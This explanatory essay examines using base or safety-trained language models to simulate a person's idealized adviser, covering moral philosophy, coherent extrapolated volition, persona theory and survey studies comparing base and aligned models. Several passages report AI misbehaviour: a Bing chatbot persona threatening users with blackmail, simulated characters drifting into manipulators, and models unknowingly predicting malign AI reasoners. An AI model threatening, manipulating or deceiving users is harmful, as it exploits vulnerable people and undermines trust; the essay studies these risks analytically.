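# Simulating a person's idealized self with a base model: the hazards and the proposed safeguards

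## What it means to consult a simulated, better-informed version of oneself

Some moral philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever a better-informed and more reflective version of that person would advise. Large language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues, can now write at length in the voice of a particular person, so someone could try to use one to simulate this adviser. They would give the model the person's letters and interviews, have the resulting character learn and think for a long time, and treat its conclusions as evidence about what the real person should value.

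Companies train commercial models to be helpful and safe assistants, and a model with that training may give an assistant's values to anyone it portrays. A base model, which hasn't had that training, has no assistant's habits, but little stops its character from becoming manipulative or cruel. Where the letters give no guidance, it will still produce an answer, based more on its training text than on the person.

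In an invented example, Ana, a 52-year-old nurse, has left a box of letters written over about thirty years and the transcript of a long interview. Her simulated self is asked whether duty to kin outranks giving strangers equal help, and whether digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, should have the vote. The letters and interview contain nothing about digital minds but plenty about kin and strangers. In one letter, Ana explains why she lent her brother money she had meant for a hospital appeal, and in the interview she describes treating every patient on her ward alike.

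### The adviser in moral philosophy

Philosophers appeal to an idealized self because people's actual desires often rest on ignorance or confusion. On the discussion forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. One solution is to count something as valuable for her if she would desire it once fully informed. This fails in some ordinary cases. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Several philosophers therefore asked what the informed self would advise the ordinary self to pursue, rather than what it would want for itself.

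crazy88 and the co-author trace the idea of a better-informed self from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton in 1986. On Railton's account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. Connie Rosati named such accounts Ideal Advisor theories in 1995. The idealized adviser is a version of the person with more information, time and clarity.

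David Sobel published four objections to these theories in 1994, and two of them apply to any attempt to simulate an adviser. One is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so there is no single idealized Ana, and the version based on her at 30 may disagree with the version based on her at 52. Sobel also worried that an adviser who had lived a far better life might judge the ordinary person better off dead, simply because her life is so much worse than the adviser's.

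In response to the problem of many voices, crazy88 and the co-author propose a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They would simulate several versions of the person, with different starting times and paths of development, and let them vote and trade. They concede that this does less to address Sobel's other worry. They also point out that if most of the lives a person could live would drive her insane, most members picked at random would be insane too.

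### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to the question of what goal to give a superintelligent machine. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his literal request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his volition, and extrapolating it means working out what a suitably altered Fred would choose. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. "Coherent" means that the machine acts only on wishes on which many people's extrapolated selves agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on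 AI alignment, gives an example. Nearly everybody might, on reflection, want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

When only one person is extrapolated, there are no differences between people to reconcile, and the result looks very much like an ideal adviser. Arbital lists three directions in which to extrapolate a mind: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing itself better. As an example of the second, someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. As an example of the third, a man might believe he wants green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of his heart, then change his mind when a printout of his emotions shows a lot of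 bitterness towards people who wear them.

Yudkowsky proposed rough measures of how far such a process can go wrong. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. It ranges from short, where she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, to long, where she would find the wish incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish becomes, whether through chance or because nobody can compute the answer. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only when one doesn't have it. The question about kin probably involves some muddle, since Ana's letter and her interview support different answers. The question about digital minds probably has wide spread, because everything she has written is compatible with many different opinions.

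Yudkowsky thought that one person helping another should not extrapolate past the point where the other would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would need different precautions, but even there he wanted extrapolated selves far removed from the present person to have much more power to warn than to command. He also remarked that calling a procedure an extrapolation of Fred's volition doesn't make it one, since somebody could apply the label to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. This warning is harder to heed with a fluent language model, because its output will sound like Fred.

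The proposal was not a finished design. Yudkowsky noted in the essay that his thinking had moved on slightly within two days, and Arbital describes the proposal as unsuitable for the first advanced AI. Advising one person is a far more modest use. The simulated Ana doesn't need control over the world, and the real Ana can refuse the advice if she is there to hear it.

Philosophers' ideal adviser theories define what is good for a person, so they must give a plausible answer in every case. crazy88 and the co-author instead present a single person's extrapolated volition as a way to find out what is good for her with reasonable accuracy. A simulated adviser is also a way of finding out, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. But someone has to show that it is right often enough and that its errors are not all in the same direction.

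### Christiano's specification of 2012

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on what he calls indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make this idea precise enough to serve as a machine's goal.

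*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on a personal blog, gives the outline. Begin with a mathematical model of one human brain. Specify an environment in which that simulated human can spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good, with as much computing power as the work requires. Whatever verdict comes out at the end defines the goal. The verdict takes the form of a utility function, a rule U that assigns a number to every possible world. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the same thought in one line:

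U(w) = how good the person would judge world w to be, once an idealized reflection had run its course.

The machine should then choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of U, given that it does a. It doesn't need to run the centuries of reflection to do this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined exactly but not feasibly computed. The hope is that a capable machine could estimate the verdict well enough to act on it.

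Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that a machine pursuing it without further restrictions would not obviously bring about terrible consequences. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

The blog essay argues that any model of a person leaves things out, and that each omission settles a moral question without appearing to. One reason to leave out hunger, for example, is that it makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what lets people feel for others who are hungry. How long the reflection should last is another such choice, and few people have strong intuitions about whether a hundred years would be better than three hundred. Whoever uses a language model to simulate Ana makes the same kind of decision when choosing which letters to include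 and when to stop her thinking.

What Christiano's specification lacked was any practicable means of modelling a person. Language models offer one that is cheap and very imperfect.

### How a language model comes to write as a person

The first stage in making a language model is pre-training. Developers take an enormous body of text, including books, news articles, computer code and web forums, and adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next in any passage. A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained to be a helpful or safe assistant. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write its function as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), the conditional probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or, often, parts of words. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it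 to the passage and repeats.

A base model learns to predict text, much of which comes from people or describes them, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what people are like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue this with an example. They gave the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who has been quietly seeking the same job. In the model's continuation, David is torn between friendship and ambition and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda and David each want and know. Similarly, to continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs something like a model of Obama. On the paper's account, pre-training yields a system rather like an author, able to produce a vast range of characters, which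 the paper calls personas.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit this idea to others, including the pseudonymous writer janus, whose essay *Simulators* (2022) separated the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear when it runs. Shanahan and colleagues took up the distinction the following year and drew a conclusion that matters a good deal for Ana. Unlike a human actor, who studies one part and then plays it, a language model commits to no single character. At any moment, a range of characters is consistent with the text so far, and each new sentence narrows that range.

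They use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. If a model is asked to think of an object and answers yes or no until the guesser gives up, it will name an object that fits all its answers. If it generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one. A simulated person, the character that a model produces when it writes as a particular human being, works in the same way. Ana's letters narrow the range of possible Anas, perhaps to a fairly small one on questions about kin and strangers. But an Ana who favours votes for digital minds and an Ana who opposes them may both fit every line she wrote, and which one the model produces could depend on chance.

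A base model can do a passable imitation of an AI assistant. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic got one to do this by starting the text with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. This is called conditioning, and it changes what the model predicts by changing the text it is given, not the model itself. If Ana's letters replaced the fourteen conversations, the most likely continuation should be something Ana would write.

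Commercial developers go further and change the model itself. They train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses more likely and harmful ones less likely. Here, "safety training" means this later training on instructions, preferences and rules; researchers also use the somewhat broader term "post-training". The result is an aligned model, which by default speaks as an assistant with its own values. Shanahan and colleagues observed that such training makes harmful output less likely but can also make a model less creative, a trade-off relevant to the dispute over Ana.

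The persona selection model is a hypothesis about what the later training changes. According to Marks and colleagues, this training leaves the author in place and refines one of its characters, called the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from models' internal activity, where Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. They found the same direction in the base models from which the assistants came, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human types. When they pushed the activity away from the assistant-like end, the models responded as if they were not AI assistants. If the hypothesis is right, an aligned model can still write as Ana, but it starts with a strong tendency to write as the Assistant.

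Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the hypothesis is. The possibilities range from a model that resembles an operating system, running characters but having no goals of its own, to one that has its own goals and plays characters only to serve them. Shanahan and colleagues firmly reject the second picture, holding that the simulator has no agency and that a base model has no true voice behind the roles. If they are wrong, Ana's advice might serve goals that belong neither to her nor to any character in the text. The scheme therefore depends on something close to the operating-system view being true, at least of the model that plays her.

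### The scheme in four steps

Put together, these parts give a procedure. Every stage of it lets in a particular kind of error.

1. Gather the record, meaning the letters, interviews, answers and other material about the real person that the model will receive. Whatever the record lacks, the simulation lacks too, and the gaps are rarely random. People write letters mostly to relatives and friends, so a reader who had only Ana's letters might well overrate the place of kin in her thinking. The interview helps, as far as the interviewer happened to ask the right questions.

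2. Condition the model on the record, so that it continues the text as Ana. Two influences other than Ana enter at this point. One is the prior, which is what the model expects people to say before it has seen anything of hers. The prior matters little where the record is rich and may decide the answer where the record is empty, as it is on digital minds. The other is the Assistant, if the model has had safety training. Between them they bear on fidelity, that is, on how closely the simulated person's words match what the real person says or would say, and researchers have begun to measure it with surveys.

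3. Let the simulated person reflect at length. She receives facts and arguments, writes out her thoughts and returns to them, perhaps over thousands of pages. Everything she writes becomes part of the text from which the model predicts her next words. Shanahan and colleagues describe how, in an ordinary conversation, the short description that set up a character gets extended or overwritten as the talk goes on, and how the model draws on the stock plots of novels and films in deciding what comes next. Ana could change in this way for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Such a change is drift: it comes from the model's text prediction and not from anything the real person would think. A real change of mind may look just the same on the page, and philosophers dispute whether there is any privileged standard for telling good reflection from bad.

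4. Take the verdict as advice. If the character has drifted into someone manipulative, this is where the harm reaches the real world, because a persuasive simulation of oneself is an unusually hard thing to argue with. The obvious safeguard is a filter, a second model that accepts, rejects or rewrites what the simulated person says. An aligned model is the natural candidate for the job, and it may reintroduce the very values that led someone to choose a base model in the first place.

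In the third step, the simulated, better-informed Ana knows only what the model has absorbed or what somebody puts in front of her, so the people who run the scheme also choose what she learns. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Asked for the reigning champions, it names France, the 2018 winners, as a knowledgeable person would have done in 2018.

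The real Ana could catch some of these errors. She can compare a verdict on kin and strangers with her own experience and say whether the reasoning is recognisably hers. A verdict on digital minds gives her much less to check, and if it came after a very long reflection, it might be too distant, in Yudkowsky's terms, for her to follow. So she tends to be least able to test the verdicts on questions where the record is also thinnest.

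As far as the published literature shows, nobody has built this scheme, and nobody seems to have proposed it as a whole. Its parts come from people with different aims. Railton wanted an account of a person's good. Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted a goal that a superintelligent machine could safely pursue, and Christiano's simulated human was a mathematical model of a brain, proposed years before any language model could hold a conversation. Marks and colleagues wanted to explain why commercial assistants behave as they do. None of these works proposes giving a nurse's letters to a base model and asking it how she ought to live, so the case for or against doing so has to come from evidence on each part.

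## Four views on which model should play the person

Anyone who wanted to consult a simulated Ana would have to decide what kind of model should play her. They could use a base model, an aligned model, or a base model whose output an aligned model checks. They could also decide that no simulation deserves any authority, and leave the conclusions to Ana. Most of the arguments that bear on this choice were made about other subjects, such as simulated survey respondents or the safety of very capable predictors, so the case for each option has to be built from that work.

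### A base model should play her

The fullest argument for base models is in Kang's Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026). Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people, either to answer surveys or to play the user when testing an AI assistant. Nearly all of them instruct a safety-trained model to act like a user, and when the results are bland or oddly agreeable, they blame language models in general. Kang thinks they have picked the wrong model, because portraying a person means predicting what that person would write, which is what models learn to do in pre-training.

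The dissertation puts this formally. Let c be the text so far, u what the person writes next, and z everything about the writer that the text may leave unstated, such as her beliefs, her wishes and what she is trying to achieve. Then

p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) p*(z | c) dz.

The probability of a reply is an average over all the writers who could have produced the text so far, weighted by how likely each writer is. Pre-training minimizes the average of −log p(u | c) over an enormous body of mostly human text, which brings the model's predictions as close as possible to how often people wrote each continuation. If the text is representative and the training succeeds, the model approximates p*. Ana's letters would be a very long c, which should leave weight only on writers much like her. Kang claims only that a model comes to behave as if it tracked who is writing, not that it computes this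 average.

Safety training shifts probability towards a narrow band of helpful and polite replies. According to Kang, a model with this training that is told to play a user will give the assistant's "interpretation" of how a user ought to behave. In one travel-planning task, the user has a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of Covid. The other party opens by asking how the user is. The human participant said they were fine, and the base model replied almost identically. The model with safety training said it was good, then immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating, which is convenient for an assistant.

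Kang gives a base model a life story to make it write as one particular person. The base model writes the stories itself, in answer to open requests such as "Tell me about yourself", and Kang then puts a story before the survey questions. The base model treats the story as the earlier part of the same document and continues it. Models with safety training are built to respond to instructions, and Kang argues that their safety training tends to override the story with politeness or with ideas about how such a person should behave. Ana's letters would play the same role as these stories, but they are true. This may make the job harder, because a story that a model invented is probably more predictable to it than thirty years of someone's real letters.

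Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, use the term "second-order simulation" for what may go wrong with an aligned model. A base model given Ana's letters writes as Ana, whereas an aligned model, if Marks and colleagues are right that it tends to start from the Assistant, writes as an Assistant who is writing as Ana. All her opinions then pass through that one character. Asked about the loan to her brother, this second Ana might add that she should have set firmer boundaries, which a tactful assistant would think but which may never have occurred to Ana.

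Grief-Albert and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their survey results. They also mention a simpler one, that safety training makes a model's output less varied, with no Assistant in between. If that is right, the case for giving Ana's part to a base model is weaker. A survey needs variety because its respondents should disagree with one another, but Ana is one person, and an answer that varies less might still be her answer. If the Assistant does stand in between, however, her answers are likely to move towards the Assistant's opinions, which matters as much for one person as for a survey.

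A defender of base models could add that the two kinds of model make different mistakes. If a base model's Ana turned vicious, a reader who knew the real one would probably notice. The Assistant's influence would be harder to spot, because it would make Ana only slightly more even-handed than she should be. Everyone who consulted a simulated self through the same model would also be pushed in the same direction. Kang cites research that finds such a lean in models with safety training, particularly towards the positions of American liberals. Kang accepts that base models have leanings too, since the web represents some people better than others, but argues that safety training adds a further distortion.

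None of this would make a simulated Ana wiser. Kang aims to match what people write, whereas the scheme depends on what Ana would conclude after far more thought than anyone has put on paper. The life stories also describe a person at a single moment, and Kang leaves changes of belief over months or years to future work. Kang doesn't recommend an unsupervised base model for the public either, warning that base models more readily produce harmful, offensive or false text and that any product built on one needs content filtering and a safety review. Someone who wanted to use a base model alone would need a further argument, perhaps that Ana is an adult who can stop reading.

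### Only an aligned model should play her

The opposite view starts from the fact that a base model will play any character. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it can support disagreeable characters as well as pleasant ones, because its training text covers all of human behaviour, good and bad. They also hold that it has no preferences of its own, so nothing in it favours Ana's good. If the text so far makes a deceiver the most likely speaker, the model will write a deceiver with Ana's voice and her memories of her brother.

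The deceiver is only a character, but its words can do real harm if a user acts on them or if it can use tools such as email. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it then matters much less whether anything behind the words has aims of its own. They cite users' reports from February 2023 that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, built into Microsoft's Bing search engine, had threatened them with blackmail or declared its love for them. A naive or vulnerable person who believes that such a character has feelings can be emotionally manipulated. Ana would be especially exposed, because this character would seem to know her better than her friends do.

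*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes a less obvious danger. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which people write text, post it online and collect it for training. Given a passage, the model infers the situation that most probably produced it, then predicts what the camera would show next. Suppose the passage reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but one with a lot of information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, might infer that there had been an earthquake.

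Whoever supplies the passage can only show the model text, such as Ana's letters followed by the start of a long reflection. They can't tell it as a fact that the real Ana has spent a century in honest reflection. The model will infer what sort of process writes such a document. For a few pages, that may well be a nurse, but for ten thousand pages of moral philosophy it might be a novelist or another AI system. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about models that predict the output of other AI systems without anyone realizing it. They argue that trusting a long chain of reasoning requires believing that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at each step. You probably shouldn't trust a person who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, or a model of merely human ability that is doing the same.

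Neither group of researchers concludes that only an aligned model should do this kind of work. Hubinger and colleagues call careful conditioning of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of a language model, partly because they think prediction, as a simple objective, is easier to instil reliably. They are also unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training. The case for using only an aligned model therefore also depends on the premise that safety training produces a reasoner Ana can trust. The Bing episode is some evidence against that premise, since Shanahan and colleagues present it as having happened despite the prompts and further training that companies use to make their assistants friendly.

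A defender could reply that imperfect protection is better than none, and that the Assistant's opinions are at least easy to find out. Ana could ask the same model about kin and strangers without showing it her letters, then compare its own answers with the ones it gives in her name. If they match closely on every question, much of the advice may be the model's rather than hers.

In one variant, the aligned model reads Ana's letters and states, in its own voice rather than hers, what it expects her to conclude after long reflection. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this estimation, and they call writing as the person emulation. They tested both on groups of survey respondents, and the models with safety training were generally the better estimators. They suggest this is because a helpful assistant, asked a factual question, draws on whatever the model has learned. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing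 the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes an adviser that would talk in much the same way. It would never tell a user what is right, only what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wished to be.

A forecast has some advantages over a performance. It can include a probability, or a statement that the letters give no basis for a view on digital minds, whereas a character who speaks as Ana will tend to give an opinion. It also avoids the risk that a voice like Ana's own will persuade her. Forecasting is closer than the other variants to Christiano's original idea, in which a machine estimates the outcome of a long reflection without running it.

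Researchers can check a forecast of survey results against the survey, but they will never have a record of the idealized Ana's conclusions to check a forecast against. The forecaster might also reintroduce the Assistant's values, because it needs some notion of wisdom to predict what a wiser Ana would think, and it could easily predict that she would come to share the Assistant's opinions.

### A base model should speak and an aligned model should check

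Kang has built something close to this arrangement and calls it a Tandem model. A base model writes N candidate replies to the same text, and a model with safety training picks the one that best fits the conversation:

û = the u in {u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ᴺ⁾} with the highest s(u, c),

where s(u, c) is the second model's score for reply u after text c. The second model may select or reject, but it may not change a word. Kang adopted this rule to keep the variety of the base model's writing. A similar critic helps with the life stories, throwing out drafts that aren't consistent.

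In both cases the second model checks for quality, not harm. But Kang separately recommends content filtering for base models, and someone who wanted two models for Ana could combine the two recommendations by having the base model write as her and the aligned model score each reply for danger. This would extend Kang's work, which concerns simulated users and never mentions idealized advisers.

The labour is divided because recognizing a harmful answer should be easier than writing a faithful one. A model writing as Ana needs her vocabulary, her history with her brother and her sense of what a ward owes its patients, and has to keep them consistent over many pages. A reader can know almost nothing about her and still notice that a passage threatens her or urges her to hide something from her family. Kang relies on a related claim, that models with safety training are better at judging which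 reply fits. If they are also better at judging harm, each model gets the job its training suits, and the Assistant never has to pretend to be anyone.

The division also limits what the Assistant can contribute. Because the Assistant may not rewrite anything, the base model produces every sentence Ana reads, with her letters in its context. The Assistant can only leave things out. It can still steer a conversation a long way by choosing repeatedly among enough candidates, but it has less power than if it wrote the sentences itself.

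Much depends on what the checker counts as harmful. Lang imagines a user who sincerely believes in coercive eugenics and whose personalized adviser strengthens his resolve. As one remedy, Lang considers excluding values far outside what present-day moral debate tolerates, much as commercial chatbots refuse to explain how to get away with murder. He concedes that this would make the adviser less personal. It also would not exclude values that are merely shallow, such as those of a teenager who hopes to become an online influencer. Lang doubts that anyone could rule these out without taking sides in disputes that a personalized adviser should leave open.

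The checker could judge only how the simulated Ana argues, rejecting threats, flattery and invented facts but allowing any conclusion. This would leave more of Ana's values alone, but it would let through a cruel verdict supported by calm and careful reasons. The checker could instead judge her conclusions, and reject an Ana who decided that strangers count for nothing. That would block the cruel verdict, along with some changes of mind that the real Ana might have reached. Most people who favour two models would presumably want the checker to judge only the arguments. They then have to show that an aligned model instructed to do so won't judge the conclusions anyway.

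### No simulation should have authority

The last view is that no choice of model would give the verdict any authority. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, whom Lang quotes, objects that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Suppose Ana has to choose between moving in with her ailing brother and staying in a job where strangers depend on her. Perhaps neither option is better, and more information may not help. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such cases hard choices and holds that people settle them by committing to one option. A simulation could still produce an answer, but the answer would only be a prediction of a commitment Ana hasn't made.

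Lang thinks this objection defeats an adviser that dictates to its user, but not one that reasons with her. In his design, the system builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, then gives the advice it expects to narrow the gap. If she rejects the advice, the system faces what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose Ana once told an interviewer that she hoped to treat strangers as she treats her family, and she now denies having that hope. The system may have misunderstood her originally, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because the hope is tiring to live by, a weakness of will that philosophers call akrasia. If the system holds her to the old aim, it may ignore a real change in her, but if it accepts whatever she says today, it may be helping her fool herself.

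What the user says and feels offers some clues. If she says she never held a value, the model is probably mistaken, but if she says she no longer holds it, she is reporting a change. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while if the old aim now feels foreign to her, she has more likely outgrown it. But people can be insincere or wrong about themselves, so Lang wants the user and the system to work out which explanation is right in conversation, which he calls co-reasoning.

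In co-reasoning, the system and the person must give each other reasons. If the system doubts Ana's account, it must be able to explain why, faithfully to how it really works. Ana must be able to explain what changed and justify her claim that the new values are now hers, though she doesn't have to justify the values themselves. A large, abrupt change with no apparent motive needs more explanation than a small one. If the evidence doesn't point either way, the system leaves its picture of her unchanged and waits. Even when it refuses to revise that picture, it can't veto anything she does.

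Lang insists that the real Ana take part, partly because the system doesn't live her life and depends on her for news of it. He also thinks she has to do the work of becoming a different sort of person herself. He draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people who aspire to a value act for reasons they can't yet fully grasp. A teacher can help a student come to love music but can't implant that love. This is awkward for a scheme in which the simulated Ana does thousands of pages of reflecting, because even if all of it were sound, the real Ana would receive a conclusion she hadn't worked out herself.

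Lang himself wants the machine to be an adviser, with more authority than a flatterer but not enough to replace the user's own judgement. Someone who gave it no authority would keep his rules for exchanging reasons but wouldn't expect Ana to defend herself against the machine's picture of her. The simulated voices would be prompts for her own thinking, and she could ignore them.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest that such prompts might help people understand their own values. People learn about their values partly from what they have done, and close friends often see patterns that the person has missed. A model with access to Ana's letters might point out that she has usually put family first in decisions about money and strangers first in decisions about illness, and she could then ask herself whether she approves. Giubilini and colleagues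 also think that choices shape people's values as well as express them, in which case there may be no finished set of values for a model to find. Their proposed system, iSAGE, is hypothetical, and they say its feasibility is uncertain.

They describe iSAGE as a "digital ethical twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, think the word "twin" is a serious mistake. It comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a computer model of something like a turbine. Sensors keep the model up to date, and engineers can measure how well it matches the real thing. Annoni and colleagues consider what could make a language model the twin of a person, and set out three readings, each more demanding than the one before:

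- *Behaviourist*: people who know her can't reliably tell its answers from hers.
- *Representational*: it also has access to the facts, memories and experiences that shaped her, and acts as one consistent agent at work, at home and among friends.
- *Phenomenal*: it also has conscious experiences like hers.

They argue that current systems fail on every reading. Whether the model is conscious hardly affects whether Ana should take its advice, but the other failures matter to that decision. Where the personal record has gaps, the model falls back on its prior. It can also be right for the wrong reason. A model of the philosopher Derek Parfit might correctly infer that he enjoyed photography from the fact that many people of his background do, when the real explanation was perhaps his trips to Venice. A simulated Ana who put family first because most people do would match the real one only by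 luck, and would be a poor guide to what Ana would think if her circumstances changed.

The evidence on the behaviourist reading is less clear than Annoni and colleagues suggest. They rely on an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues put ten questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, collected four answers to each from a language model trained further on his writings, and asked people to pick out Dennett's answers. Annoni and colleagues report that experts and readers of a philosophy blog could do this reliably. Lang, citing the same experiment, reports that the answers were not "reliably distinguishable". The two papers may differ because a guess among five answers would be right 20% of the time, so people could do much better than chance and still make many mistakes.

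Annoni and colleagues expect misplaced trust to be the main harm from the label. People who think they are talking to someone's twin may credit it with intentions and feelings, and confide in it more than they should. Relatives making medical decisions for a patient might defer to a system that copies her mannerisms, even when they know something about her wishes that its answers don't reflect. To show that a metaphor can affect decisions, they cite research in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured social reform, while people who read about it as a "predator" preferred tougher enforcement. They suggest "role-playing system" or "linguistic pattern engine" as more honest names, without settling on either. "Role-playing" comes from Shanahan and colleagues, who apply it to every character a language model produces. Kang uses it more narrowly, for an assistant following instructions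 to be someone else.

A more modest name wouldn't stop the voice from influencing Ana, which Lang discusses as the interference problem. Studies of automation bias have found that people readily trust machines more than they should, and he thinks the same could happen with claims about a person's own values. If Ana accepts that she is at heart someone who puts family first, she may begin to act that way and so make it true. He thinks the risk is greater if she consults the system constantly, if it plays on her emotions, or if she is isolated and impressionable. He recommends that by default the system use only text and stick to neutrally worded facts. Listening to several simulated Anas who disagreed might also help, since she couldn't defer to all of them.

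The drawback of giving simulations no authority is that the person whose limitations prompted the scheme still makes the final decision. Ana may reflect for an hour each evening and still be ignorant or confused about what she wants. If she has died or can no longer reason, she can't reflect at all, and her family would have to manage without the simulation or give it some authority after all.

Part of the case against simulated authority doesn't depend on evidence. If certain decisions count only when Ana makes them herself, even a perfect simulation couldn't make them for her. The rest of the disagreement is about five questions that evidence or argument might settle.

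| View | What its holders fear most | Which questions could change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| A base model alone | The Assistant's opinions reach Ana as if they were her own | Do models without safety training portray people more faithfully? What does the simulator supply where the record ends? |
| An aligned model alone, either speaking as Ana or forecasting her conclusions | A manipulative character speaks to Ana in her own voice | Does a simulated person turn into another character over a long reflection? |
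| A base model with an aligned model as checker | Either model, left to itself, misleads Ana in its own way | Can an aligned model check the output without imposing its values? |
| No simulation with authority | Ana gives up decisions that only she can make | Can anyone tell a changed mind from a failed simulation? |

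## Whether models without safety training portray people more faithfully

The case for letting a base model play Ana depends on whether models without safety training reproduce people more accurately than models with it. Researchers have mostly tested this with surveys, because they can ask a model questions that thousands of people have already answered.

The usual measure of error is total variation distance. Suppose 60% of nurses say that family comes first and 40% disagree, while a model's simulated nurses split 85% to 15%. The distance is half the sum of the gaps, ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so a quarter of the simulated nurses would have to change their answers to match the real ones. In general,

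TVD(H, M) = ½ Σᵢ |H(i) − M(i)|,

where H(i) and M(i) are the shares of real and simulated people who choose answer i. Zero is a perfect match, and 1 means that the two groups have no answers in common.

Researchers compare this error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share and so uses no knowledge of the people. A uniform guess about the nurses would be off by only 0.10. The model in the example does worse because it exaggerates the nurses' views, even though it gets their direction right.

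### Three base models and their aligned counterparts

In an August 2026 study, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with the aligned models built from them. They used Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. The two models in each pair share their pre-training, so most of the difference between them should come from the later training.

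The 59 questions, each with four possible answers, were about economic matters and came from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans in September 2019. In seven separate conditions, the models represented Americans in general, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with upper incomes.

To test emulation, the researchers gave each base model the start of an interview in which the participant had just said, for instance, that she was a Democrat. The model then wrote her reply to the next question. The researchers instructed the aligned models to answer as a person with that attribute. Neither kind of prompt included the four answer options. Each model wrote 100 replies to every question, and another language model matched each reply to an option. Its classifications matched a human annotator's 74% of the time on a sample of 200 replies, and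 it classified about one in six of the base models' replies as unusable, so the measurements are somewhat rough. To test estimation, the researchers showed the models the options and asked what percentage of the group would choose each.

The average errors in total variation distance were as follows.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, aligned | Estimation, base | Estimation, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
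| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model emulated people better than its aligned counterpart in every pair and every condition. This is good evidence for Kang's position, at least for short answers about money.

The base models beat the uniform guess, whose average error was 0.271, in only 11 of 21 comparisons, though the aligned models never beat it when they wrote as respondents. All three base models did better than the guess for Democrats and the very liberal, and none did for Republicans or the very conservative. This split came mainly from the guess, which had an error of 0.325 for Democrats and 0.250 for Republicans because Democrats' answers were further from an even split. The base models' own errors were only slightly larger for the two conservative groups, so the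 split is weak evidence of political bias.

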